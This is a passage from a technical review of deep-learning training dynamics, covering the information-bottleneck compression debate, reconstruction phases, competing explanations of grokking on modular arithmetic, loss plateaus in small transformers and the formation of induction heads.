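Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to noise in SGD. At around epoch 350, the average gradient became smaller than its fluctuations between minibatches, much like the drop in alignment that Feng and Tu later used to date their boundary. From then on, in their account, the weights diffuse at random among settings with low training error, and approach the most disordered distribution that the training error allows. They argued that this also maximises $H(X \mid T)$, the uncertainty that remains about the input, and since $H(X)$ is fixed, $I(X;T)$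 has to fall.

### Objections to the measurement and the mechanism

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues ran the original code and reproduced both phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit. The network still learned the task, but $I(X;T)$ rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU, measured with a different estimator instead of bins.

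A model with a single hidden neuron illustrates the difference. Its input $X$ follows a normal distribution, and its activation is $\tanh(wX)$, sorted into 30 bins. The input determines the bin, so the measured information equals the entropy of the bins. With $w = 1$, the activations are spread over all the bins, and 9 per cent land in the two outermost ones. With $w = 10$ this share is 87 per cent, and with $w = 100$ it is 99 per cent. The measured information therefore falls towards 1 bit, the entropy of a fair coin toss. Weights usually grow during training, so in a tanh network that starts with small weights, the measured information will rise and then fall. With ReLU, half the inputs give exactly zero, and the activations for the other half spread out further as $w$ grows, so the measured information keeps rising.

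The true mutual information does not change in this way. A network without internal noise always gives the same activations for the same input. If the inputs are continuous, $I(X;T)$ is generally infinite. For a finite set of inputs, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a tanh network gives different inputs different activations for almost any choice of weights. In the original experiment, $I(X;T)$ was therefore 12 bits at every epoch. When they repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves flattened out towards this value. The fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed therefore depended on the width of their bins, which are not part of the network's computation.

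The binned quantity could be misnamed and still be a useful statistic, so Saxe and colleagues also tested whether it tracks generalisation. Tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data compressed but still overfitted modestly. For linear networks, they could calculate the information exactly after assuming some noise in the measurement. None of these networks compressed, but some generalised well and others overfitted badly. Networks can therefore generalise well or poorly whether or not they compress.

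Experiments also counted against the explanation that gradient noise causes compression. Tanh networks compressed just as much when trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the minibatch noise. The average gradient also fell below its fluctuations in networks that never compressed. Saxe and colleagues found a gap in the reasoning as well. Diffusion might maximise the disorder of the weights across many runs, but that has no general link to $H(X \mid T)$, which measures uncertainty about the inputs to a single trained network.

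One of their experiments supports part of the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that contained only noise. The network's information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the relevant inputs grew. It discarded the noise while it was still fitting the task, and its total information about the input never went through a phase of decline.

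### Clustering of representations

Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful by adding random noise to every hidden neuron, both in training and in use. The noise can make nearby activations hard to tell apart, so $I(X;T)$ is finite and can change. A little noise hardly affects what a network learns. Their convolutional network for MNIST made about 50 validation errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but 2,200 at a standard deviation of 0.5.

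In a noisy version of the original tanh network, compression did occur. The information in the fifth layer grew until epoch 28, and from around epoch 80 it fell as the activations for inputs of the same class gathered into clusters. Binned entropy followed a similar pattern, because clustered activations occupy few bins. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had measured this clustering. The clustering is a real change in the network, but it changes the distances between activations, which do not affect the true mutual information of a noiseless network.

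Their results also contradict the view that compression needs saturating activations, since a noisy linear network compressed too, by forming clusters. But clustering isn't needed for good generalisation. When they added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, compression disappeared and test accuracy was 98 per cent, compared with 97 per cent with compression. The test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200 in the compressing network, but did not rise in the network with the penalty.

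The timing of compression is also a problem for a two-phase account. In the MNIST network, distances within classes had already separated from distances between classes in the last two layers after one epoch. Individual neurons in the third layer continued to compress gradually over the 128 epochs of training. Compression looks more like one process that starts early and continues than a phase that begins after fitting ends.

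Later measurements have not settled how general compression is. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell adapted the estimator to the range of the activations and found compression without saturation (*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). The amount of compression varied a lot with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. A review, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), calls the results on compression in supervised learning inconsistent.

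Results for language models are also mixed. In *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters first gains information about its outputs and then loses information about its inputs, moving towards the bound. A smaller model completes the first phase but then oscillates and drifts slowly away from the bound. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that residual connections are one reason not to expect compression in transformers, because they add each layer's input to its output, which tends to preserve information. Li and colleagues use "consolidation" to mean a fall in effective rank, which is different from a loss of information about the inputs.

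### Phases in how well a layer reconstructs its input

One way to avoid estimating mutual information is to test directly how much of the input can be recovered. In *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, Schneider and Prabhushankar (2023) paused training at several points and fitted a second network, a decoder, to reproduce the input $x$ from a layer's activations. The reconstruction error is $\|\hat{x} - x\|^2$, where $\hat{x}$ is the decoder's output. They tested two common image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-10, and a single-layer classifier, using MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

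The error stayed nearly constant for the first few iterations, then fell, and finally rose while classification accuracy kept improving. This pattern was clearest in the layers closest to the output and not noticeable near the input. The flat start is the weakest part of the finding, because Schneider and Prabhushankar measured at iterations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and even a smooth decay looks flat at first on a logarithmic time axis. The later minimum does not have this problem, because a fall followed by a rise would appear on any time axis.

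They proved that the reconstruction error falls and then rises for a single-layer classifier on simplified data. Each class has its own set of input features, which are strong in half of its examples and weak in the rest. Early in training, the output for the correct class grows quickly on the strong examples and more slowly on the weak ones. The outputs then reveal both the class and the strength of the features, which helps the decoder. Later the weak examples catch up, and the correct-class probability approaches 1 for all examples. The outputs still reveal the class but no longer the strength, so reconstruction gets worse. This requires a loss that keeps rewarding confident classification, but it doesn't require gradient noise. The proof does not extend to deeper networks.

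This suggests that long training removes information that another task might need. To test this, Schneider and Prabhushankar froze image classifiers at different points in training and fitted a linear classifier to their activations for a new task, such as CIFAR-10 after training on CIFAR-100, or naming an image's dominant colour channel. Accuracy on the new task peaked at roughly the point where reconstruction was best, then declined. They therefore recommend stopping pretraining well before performance on the original task peaks; exactly when depends on how similar the two tasks are. The evidence covers only small image classifiers with frozen features, so it is a weak guide to pretraining a language model, whose original task is far broader.

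### Do grokking, double descent and compression share a cause?

In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh argue that the fit-then-compress sequence also underlies grokking and epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again during a single run. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) credits Nakkiran and co-authors (2019) with first reporting epoch-wise double descent in deep networks, and reproduces it on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of the labels wrong.

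They trained two-layer transformers on two tasks, division modulo 96 and composing permutations of five objects, for a million steps each. On division, the training error fell to zero at about 5,000 steps. At about the same time, information about the input peaked and test error began its second descent. Test accuracy reached its maximum near step 100,000, when the information also stopped changing. On permutations, the information peak, the second descent and the start of generalisation all came at about 100,000 steps.

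The turning points moved together when the task changed, which supports De Mello Koch and Ghosh's claim. But the three measurements are not independent. Test accuracy and test error describe the same predictions from the same run, so a rise in one has to coincide with a fall in the other. Only the mutual information gives separate evidence of timing, and they do not name the estimator they used. This omission matters because their networks have no internal noise and a finite set of inputs, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the estimator can create the curve under those conditions. The definition of the boundary also changes. Their introduction places it where training accuracy becomes perfect, but for permutations they compare the start of generalisation, which comes later.

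Even if three independent measures of timing agreed, they would not establish the proposed common cause, since something else that changes at that time could produce all three effects. A better test is to remove one effect and see whether the others disappear too. Replacing tanh with ReLU removed the measured compression in Saxe and colleagues' experiments, and the networks still generalised. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), double descent was strong only in wide networks with enough wrong labels, and test error fell steadily at every network width when no labels had been corrupted. With the most label noise, the first minimum in test error was lower than the second, so stopping early worked better than training to the end. Division and permutation tables contain no wrong labels, so it is doubtful that the hump in their test error is the same effect.

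Explanations of double descent also differ from the compression story. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) attributes it to parts of the problem that the network learns at different speeds. Each part has its own U-shaped test error, and if the minima fall at different times, the total error can fall, rise and fall again. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues instead compare the learning speeds of the layers that build the representation and the final linear layer that reads it out. In grokking on arithmetic tasks, they found that the representation improves gradually from early on while the final layer is biased towards the training examples. They traced an example of double descent, and a reported case of grokking on MNIST, to unusual training settings that damaged the representation and misaligned the final layer.

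A more explicit candidate for a shared cause comes from Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*. Let $V$ be the average squared distance between an input's representation and the mean for its class, after rescaling. If one adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to make the information finite, then

$$I(X;T) - I(T;Y) \le \frac{V}{2\sigma^2}$$

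The left side is the information about the input that is irrelevant to the label. A second inequality bounds the test error from above, and this bound also falls as $V$ shrinks. Sakamoto and Sato also show that, depending on the strength of weight decay, clusters in the training data can tighten long after the network has fitted the labels. Tighter clusters could therefore produce both compression and late generalisation.

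This is a mechanism rather than a coincidence of timing, and it fits Goldfeld and colleagues' finding that clustering drives compression. However, both inequalities give only upper limits, so a network can generalise well without tight clusters, as the one with the orthonormality penalty did. The result on timing also does not explain De Mello Koch and Ghosh's runs, which used no weight decay.

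## Arithmetic tasks in which generalisation follows memorisation

Grokking is the best-understood case of phases in training, because researchers have worked out what algorithm the network ends up with. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where $x/y$ is the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$, ignoring multiples of 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

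The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25 to 30 per cent of the table, each one-point reduction in that percentage raised the median time to 99 per cent test accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent would make the median time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. For some tables, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network only memorised the training examples, even with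 95 per cent of the entries.

Weight decay was the most helpful of the changes to training that Power and colleagues tried. It more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most of the others. But the division run with the million-step delay used no weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with explanations of the delay that rely on it.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The training set held 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. They used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay. They computed each update from the whole training set, so one epoch is one step. Test accuracy rose only after about 10,000 epochs.

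They then worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It places each number $a$ on a circle, at the angle $w_k a$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, by storing the sine and cosine of that angle. The whole number $k$ is a frequency. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles. If $\theta$ is the angle for $a$ and $\varphi$ the angle for $b$, the network uses a rule from school trigonometry,

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

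and the matching formula for the sine. The attention heads and the layer of neurons after them compute the products. The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ a score, called a logit:

$$o_c = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a + b - c))$$

At the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1 and the logit is at its maximum. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each $e^{o_c}$ by the sum of these terms over all $c$.

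For example, with $k = 14$, the number 60 is at 156.1 degrees on the circle and 70 is at 242.1. These angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is the same point as 38.2 degrees because a full turn returns to the start. The number 17 is also at 38.2 degrees, and 17 is the remainder when 130 is divided by 113.

A single frequency is not enough, however, because 9 sits at 41.4 degrees, only about 3 degrees from the right answer. The main network in the study used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each with different near misses. If all five cosines had equal weight, four of the candidate answers to 60 + 70 would score as follows.

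| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 16 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

There is strong evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Performance collapsed when Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from the logits, but the loss fell by 70 per cent when they deleted everything else. Four more networks trained from other seeds used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

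### The circuit grows before test accuracy jumps

A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could measure how much of it was already present at earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change while the visible score is still flat.

- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the waves at the key frequencies. It is low if the general circuit alone can solve the task.
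- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can answer the training questions from memory.

These measures divide the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat and high | rises | begins to fall |
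| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The jump in test performance comes during clean-up, after the general circuit has been growing smoothly for thousands of epochs, so it is a poor guide to when the network learned to add. Before clean-up, the network contains both the memorised solution and the general one. They agree on the training questions, but on new questions the memorising weights add wrong scores to the circuit's correct ones, and the answer is usually wrong. The network gives the circuit's answers once weight decay has removed enough of the memorising weights. Manually deleting the frequencies the circuit does not use has a similar effect, and it improved accuracy before clean-up had happened in training.

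Memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, so the first boundary was stable across seeds. The timing of the other two phases varied. The restricted loss curve also bends at about the time the test loss starts to drop, so it is not perfectly smooth.

A more serious limitation is that the measures depend on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies because the trained network used them. As a check, they computed the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and took the largest value, which gave broadly similar curves without knowledge of the final frequencies. But this version still requires knowing that the network will use waves, and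 none of the measures predicts when the jump will happen.

The weights in these runs also became concentrated in a few frequencies, which was another sign of clean-up. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) suggests that a compact circuit may not be a reliable mark of generalisation. On modular addition, the same periodic computation appeared in circuits that ranged from concentrated to almost fully distributed, depending on the learning rule. Applying the paper's intervention after grokking redistributed the circuit's outgoing weights without changing test accuracy.

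### The same phases on other groups

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the phases occur only with addition. They trained networks on other groups. A group is a set of operations in which combining any two gives an operation in the set. Their main example was the 120 permutations of five objects, where the order of operations matters. Swapping two objects and then rotating all five usually gives a different result from rotating first.

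The elements of a group can be represented as matrices, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. The trained networks learned such matrices for the inputs, multiplied them and compared the product with each candidate answer. Addition by rotation is the special case where the matrices represent rotations of a circle.

The main network learned two sets of matrices. In the simpler set, each matrix has a single entry, +1 or −1, which shows whether a permutation consists of an even or an odd number of swaps. The network learned this set around epoch 250, but the set only narrows 120 possible answers to 60. The other set, of 4-by-4 matrices, appeared around epoch 50,000. Removing the 4-by-4 matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the simpler set raised it only to 0.0009.

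Restricted and excluded loss again showed memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up, with some overlap, and test performance again jumped during clean-up. Chughtai and colleagues found the matrix method in networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each. Which sets of matrices a network learned, and how many, varied with the seed. In one run, test performance jumped twice because the network learned two sets at different times. The order of the phases therefore seems more reproducible than what the network learns in them.

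### Does weight decay cause the switch?

Nanda and colleagues suspected that weight decay drives both circuit formation and clean-up, because the sum of squared weights fell during both. Without weight decay, their network did not grok and the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay.

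*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a theory with testable predictions. Weight decay penalises a large weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared weights. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its prediction loss by raising the logits of the right answers, but this takes larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm. Training therefore gradually shifts weight from inefficient circuits to efficient ones. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

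They checked this logic in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one general and one memorised, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. The test loss never fell when the general table was less efficient than the memorised one, and it fell without delay when both tables were equally quick to learn.

Memorising another example requires extra parameter norm, whereas a general circuit already covers it. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which memorising starts to need more norm than the general circuit. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. The norm needed for a given logit grew with the number of examples in these networks, but not in networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit.

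The theory also predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise during further training. Varma and colleagues took a network with perfect test accuracy on modular addition and continued training it on a small part of the table. The network had already seen all these examples, so learning new ones could not explain a drop in accuracy. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to near zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. As the theory predicted, the drop occurred at a sharp threshold in subset size, and the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay.

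They also expected that a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling test accuracy near the critical size. At least six of 200 runs clearly did. This is weaker support, because the theory allowed this outcome but did not require it.

The critical size depended on the network's starting weights. A network trained from random weights on about 2,000 examples reached a test accuracy of about 70 per cent, while networks that started from a general solution fell to that level only with 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified for this reason. They also consider the theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, and suggest that some other tendency of gradient descent has the same effect when weight decay is absent.

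### Grokking while the weight norm rises

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They argue that the network first fits the training data using its initial internal features, which hardly change (lazy training), and only later learns features that suit the task (rich training).

The two accounts make different predictions. If grokking requires a shift to a solution with a smaller norm, it should not happen while the norm is growing. If grokking is a delay in learning features, it could happen however the norm changes, and making training less lazy should remove the delay. Kumar and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked even though its weight norm rose.

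They explained the delay in a task simple enough for calculation. The inputs $x$ are random vectors with $D$ entries, the target is $\frac{1}{2}(\beta \cdot x)^2$ for a fixed direction $\beta$, and the network is

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(w_i \cdot x), \qquad \phi(h) = h + \frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the scale of the output. When $\alpha$ is large, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a lot, so the network can fit the data with its features almost unchanged. At the start, the network's tangent kernel gives linear functions of the input a weight of $1/D$ and quadratic functions only $2\epsilon/D^2$. With $D = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, linear functions have 100 times the weight of quadratic ones. The target has no linear part, but the network first fits the training points with a linear function, and the test loss rises. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs,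 the weights $w_i$ begin to line up with $\beta$, and the test loss falls.

This also explains why grokking occurs only with an intermediate amount of data. With its initial features, the network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to generalise, but with learned features it needs only about $D$. Between these values it can generalise only by changing its features, so it generalises late. With far more than $D^2$ examples, the training and test losses fall together.

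Lowering $\alpha$ removed the delay in this task, in a network trained on MNIST, and in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. The transformer result doesn't cleanly separate the two theories, because the transformer was trained with weight decay, and rescaling the output also changes how large the logits can be for a given norm. The runs without weight decay are better evidence, and they show that grokking does not require a falling norm.

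The lazy-to-rich account, however, offers no obvious reason for ungrokking. A network that has grokked already has good features, and delayed feature learning does not explain why it would lose them when the dataset shrinks, whereas circuit efficiency does. The two theories may explain different things, with the lazy-to-rich account covering why generalisation is slow to arrive and circuit efficiency covering which solution the network ends up with under weight decay.

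### Early and late biases

Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and a training procedure's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of them rather than others. Lyu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that, for several set-ups, this bias can change during a run. With large starting weights and a small amount of weight decay, training first approaches a solution that overfits. The late bias then moves the weights towards a solution that generalises, and test accuracy rises sharply. They note that other late biases could have this effect without weight decay, though perhaps with a less sharp transition.

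*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which the network converges quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one. These results make the lazy-to-rich picture more precise, and they are consistent with weight decay being one of the forces that end lazy training.

The length of the delay follows from a short calculation if weight decay controls it. Suppose that the squared norm shrinks exponentially at a rate $r$ from its value $V_{\text{mem}}$ after memorisation, and that the network generalises when it reaches $V_{\text{post}}$. The delay is then

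$$\frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports delays that fit such a law. Memorising addition modulo 97 required a norm of about 3,900, and the delay was 960 steps. For multiplication modulo 97, the norm was about 9,600 and the delay was 3,320 steps. In sparse parity, the network must determine whether an odd number of a few relevant bits are on. Training and test accuracy rose together on this task, which the paper attributes to the lack of a gap between the two norms.

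The difference between addition and multiplication is puzzling, however, because multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime $p$ is the same task as adding modulo $p-1$ once the symbols are renamed, as Power and colleagues point out, and the network has no access to the names. Something other than the operation probably made memorising so much more demanding. The correlation between norm and delay also does not show which causes which, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of the weight norm as still unclear.

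### Rounding errors

Even if weight decay is not essential, networks like Nanda and colleagues' fail to grok without regularisation. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to limited numerical precision. A network that already gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss by making its logits more extreme. Eventually, rounding removes the small terms from the softmax sum. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so if the right answer's logit exceeds a rival's by 17, the rival contributes $e^{-17}$, or about 0.00000004, and adding that to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, the gradient vanishes and learning stops.

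Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers delays this collapse, and test performance rises further before it happens. Prieto and colleagues also replaced the exponentials with a function that grows more slowly, and networks then grokked on the usual tasks without regularisation. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the logits small enough for training to continue. This also fits the results of Kumar and colleagues, whose modular arithmetic network used the squared error, which involves no softmax. But rounding explains only why a network may never generalise, not why it memorises first.

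*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) greatly shortened or eliminated the delay by restricting networks to match the symmetries of modular addition, which limited freedoms such as unbounded growth in the size of activations. This adds to the evidence from Hu and colleagues' work with normalisation layers that the delay depends on the set-up.

### Grokking in language model pretraining

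Grokking, as Power and colleagues defined it, requires a fixed training set that the network can master while still failing on new examples. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, drawing new pairs at every step from about ten billion possibilities. The training and test losses coincided throughout, so there was no grokking, though the loss still fell in several steps as the network learned the different digits of the answer. When they limited the training set to 700 examples, a gap opened between training and test loss and the network grokked.

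Jumps can therefore occur without grokking. In pretraining, a model usually sees most of its text only once or a few times, so a sudden gain could resemble the steps in five-digit addition, with no memorised solution to remove. Grokking in the original sense is more plausible for text that recurs often enough for the model to memorise it.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) examines whether grokking occurs in large language models and proposes monitoring the move from memorisation to generalisation without a test set. The answer depends on how grokking is defined. A loose definition would include a benchmark score that rises after the loss on related training text has levelled off. But the benchmark tests something different from predicting that text, so the score may lag simply because the benchmark is harder. The original definition requires a long period of poor performance, followed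 by a rise, on held-out examples of the same kind as the memorised ones.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that grokking is relevant because high-quality human text is running out, and much longer training on the same data might turn memorisation into understanding. The small experiments give reasons to doubt this. Power and colleagues found that, near the smallest workable dataset, a slight reduction in data greatly increased the training needed. The theory of Varma and colleagues predicts that more training will not help at all below the critical dataset size. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in a non-standard set-up, and the effect was usually less dramatic than in arithmetic.

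Varma and colleagues give a further reason not to expect one clear switch in a language model. In modular addition, one group of circuits is quick to learn but inefficient and another is slow to learn but efficient, with nothing in between. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably differ widely in how fast they form and how much parameter norm they need. Even if some of them replaced memorised answers abruptly, they would do so at different times, and the total loss might show no jump.

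## What forms inside small transformers during a loss plateau

Even when every training step uses new examples, as in some experiments on five-digit addition, a small transformer's loss can stay flat for a long time and then drop. The network has no memorised solution to remove in this case. In several experiments that looked inside the network, the slow part was learning which earlier tokens to draw information from.

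### Attention

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. For each position $i$, an attention head uses learned matrices to compute three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys at the same and earlier positions, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

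$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. Another learned matrix transforms $z_i$, and the network adds the result to the vector at position $i$. Position $i$ "attends to" position $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large. The full table of weights is called the attention map. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions information comes from, while the values carry the information itself. Most transformers also have a feed-forward network in each layer, which processes every position separately.

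### Sums over a moving window

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks with known solutions. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers and must write 16 more. The first output copies the first input, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17. An input that begins 5, 9, 14, 3 should give an output that begins 5, 14, 6, 0.

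Gopalani and Hu trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head. They removed the softmax from the attention formula because earlier researchers had attributed plateaus to the small gradients softmax can produce. Even without softmax, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly.

During the plateau, the network had already learned part of the solution: it copied the first number correctly. Its other outputs were mostly repetitions. The share of outputs equal to the next one rose to about 0.8 within 50 steps, compared with about 0.06 in the correct answers. The internal vectors at all output positions except the first also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither effect was present before training, so gradient descent produced both.

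Attention improved while the loss was nearly flat. Each output needs only one or two inputs, so Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total attention on those inputs. It rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but this share grew noticeably, and the repetition and similarity declined.

To test whether attention controls the plateau, researchers changed the attention during training. Multiplying the attention to the right inputs by 10 from the first step made the network learn sooner. The similarity between vectors peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95, and only briefly. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 had the opposite effect, with a much longer plateau and more repetition. But a factor of 10 also enlarges the gradients that reach those inputs, so this test does not cleanly separate the effect of a better attention map from that of faster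 learning.

A second test avoids this problem. Gopalani and Hu took the embeddings and the query and key matrices from a finished run, froze them and trained the rest of the network from scratch. The plateau disappeared, and the similarity reached only about 0.45, or about 0.15 when they also supplied the value and output matrices. Supplying a trained feed-forward network or trained embeddings instead left a substantial plateau. So attention was the bottleneck in this task, not just one of several parts that each save some time when already trained.

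Other tasks produced different partial solutions. A network that had to rearrange a sequence first produced the right tokens in the wrong order, and one that added four-digit numbers first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. The loss plateau was very short for copying or reversing a sequence, and there was no noticeable plateau when the correct answer was one token repeated 16 times. Gopalani and Hu suggest that the repetition appears early because repetitive sequences are easier to learn. They do not explain why attention is so slow to learn in the other tasks.

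They also looked for repetition and parallel vectors in two families of openly released language models, Pythia and OLMo-2, using questions from a school science test. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity between the vectors for eight generated tokens was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were a single token repeated, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600.

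This shows that large models go through a similar early state, but not that learning attention ends it, because nobody altered attention in these runs. A simpler explanation may be enough for the language models. A model that has learned only token frequencies so far should make the same prediction at every position, and parallel vectors are one way to do that.

### Induction heads

The best-known structure that forms abruptly in language models is the induction head, an attention head that helps continue repeated text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. If we treat each word as one token, the mechanism has two steps.

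1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" at the position of "Dursley" attends to the token before it and adds to the vector there the information that this token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" has a query that matches this information. It attends to "Dursley" and raises the logit of that token.

The second step uses the result of the first, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to carry out both. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even pairs the model has never seen together. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

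"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers and connected induction heads to in-context learning, defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. The paper measures this improvement as the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. This score was below 0.15 early in training, rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed near 0.4 in models of many sizes. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

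Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss began to fall faster again, which produced a bump in the loss curve. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with the bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

Some predictions got worse during the bump, as the mechanism implies. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". The loss on "Potter" rose because the model now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

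All of this is evidence from timing, and Olsson and colleagues point out that a common cause could explain it. At that moment, the model might be learning to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\, k_{j-1}$$

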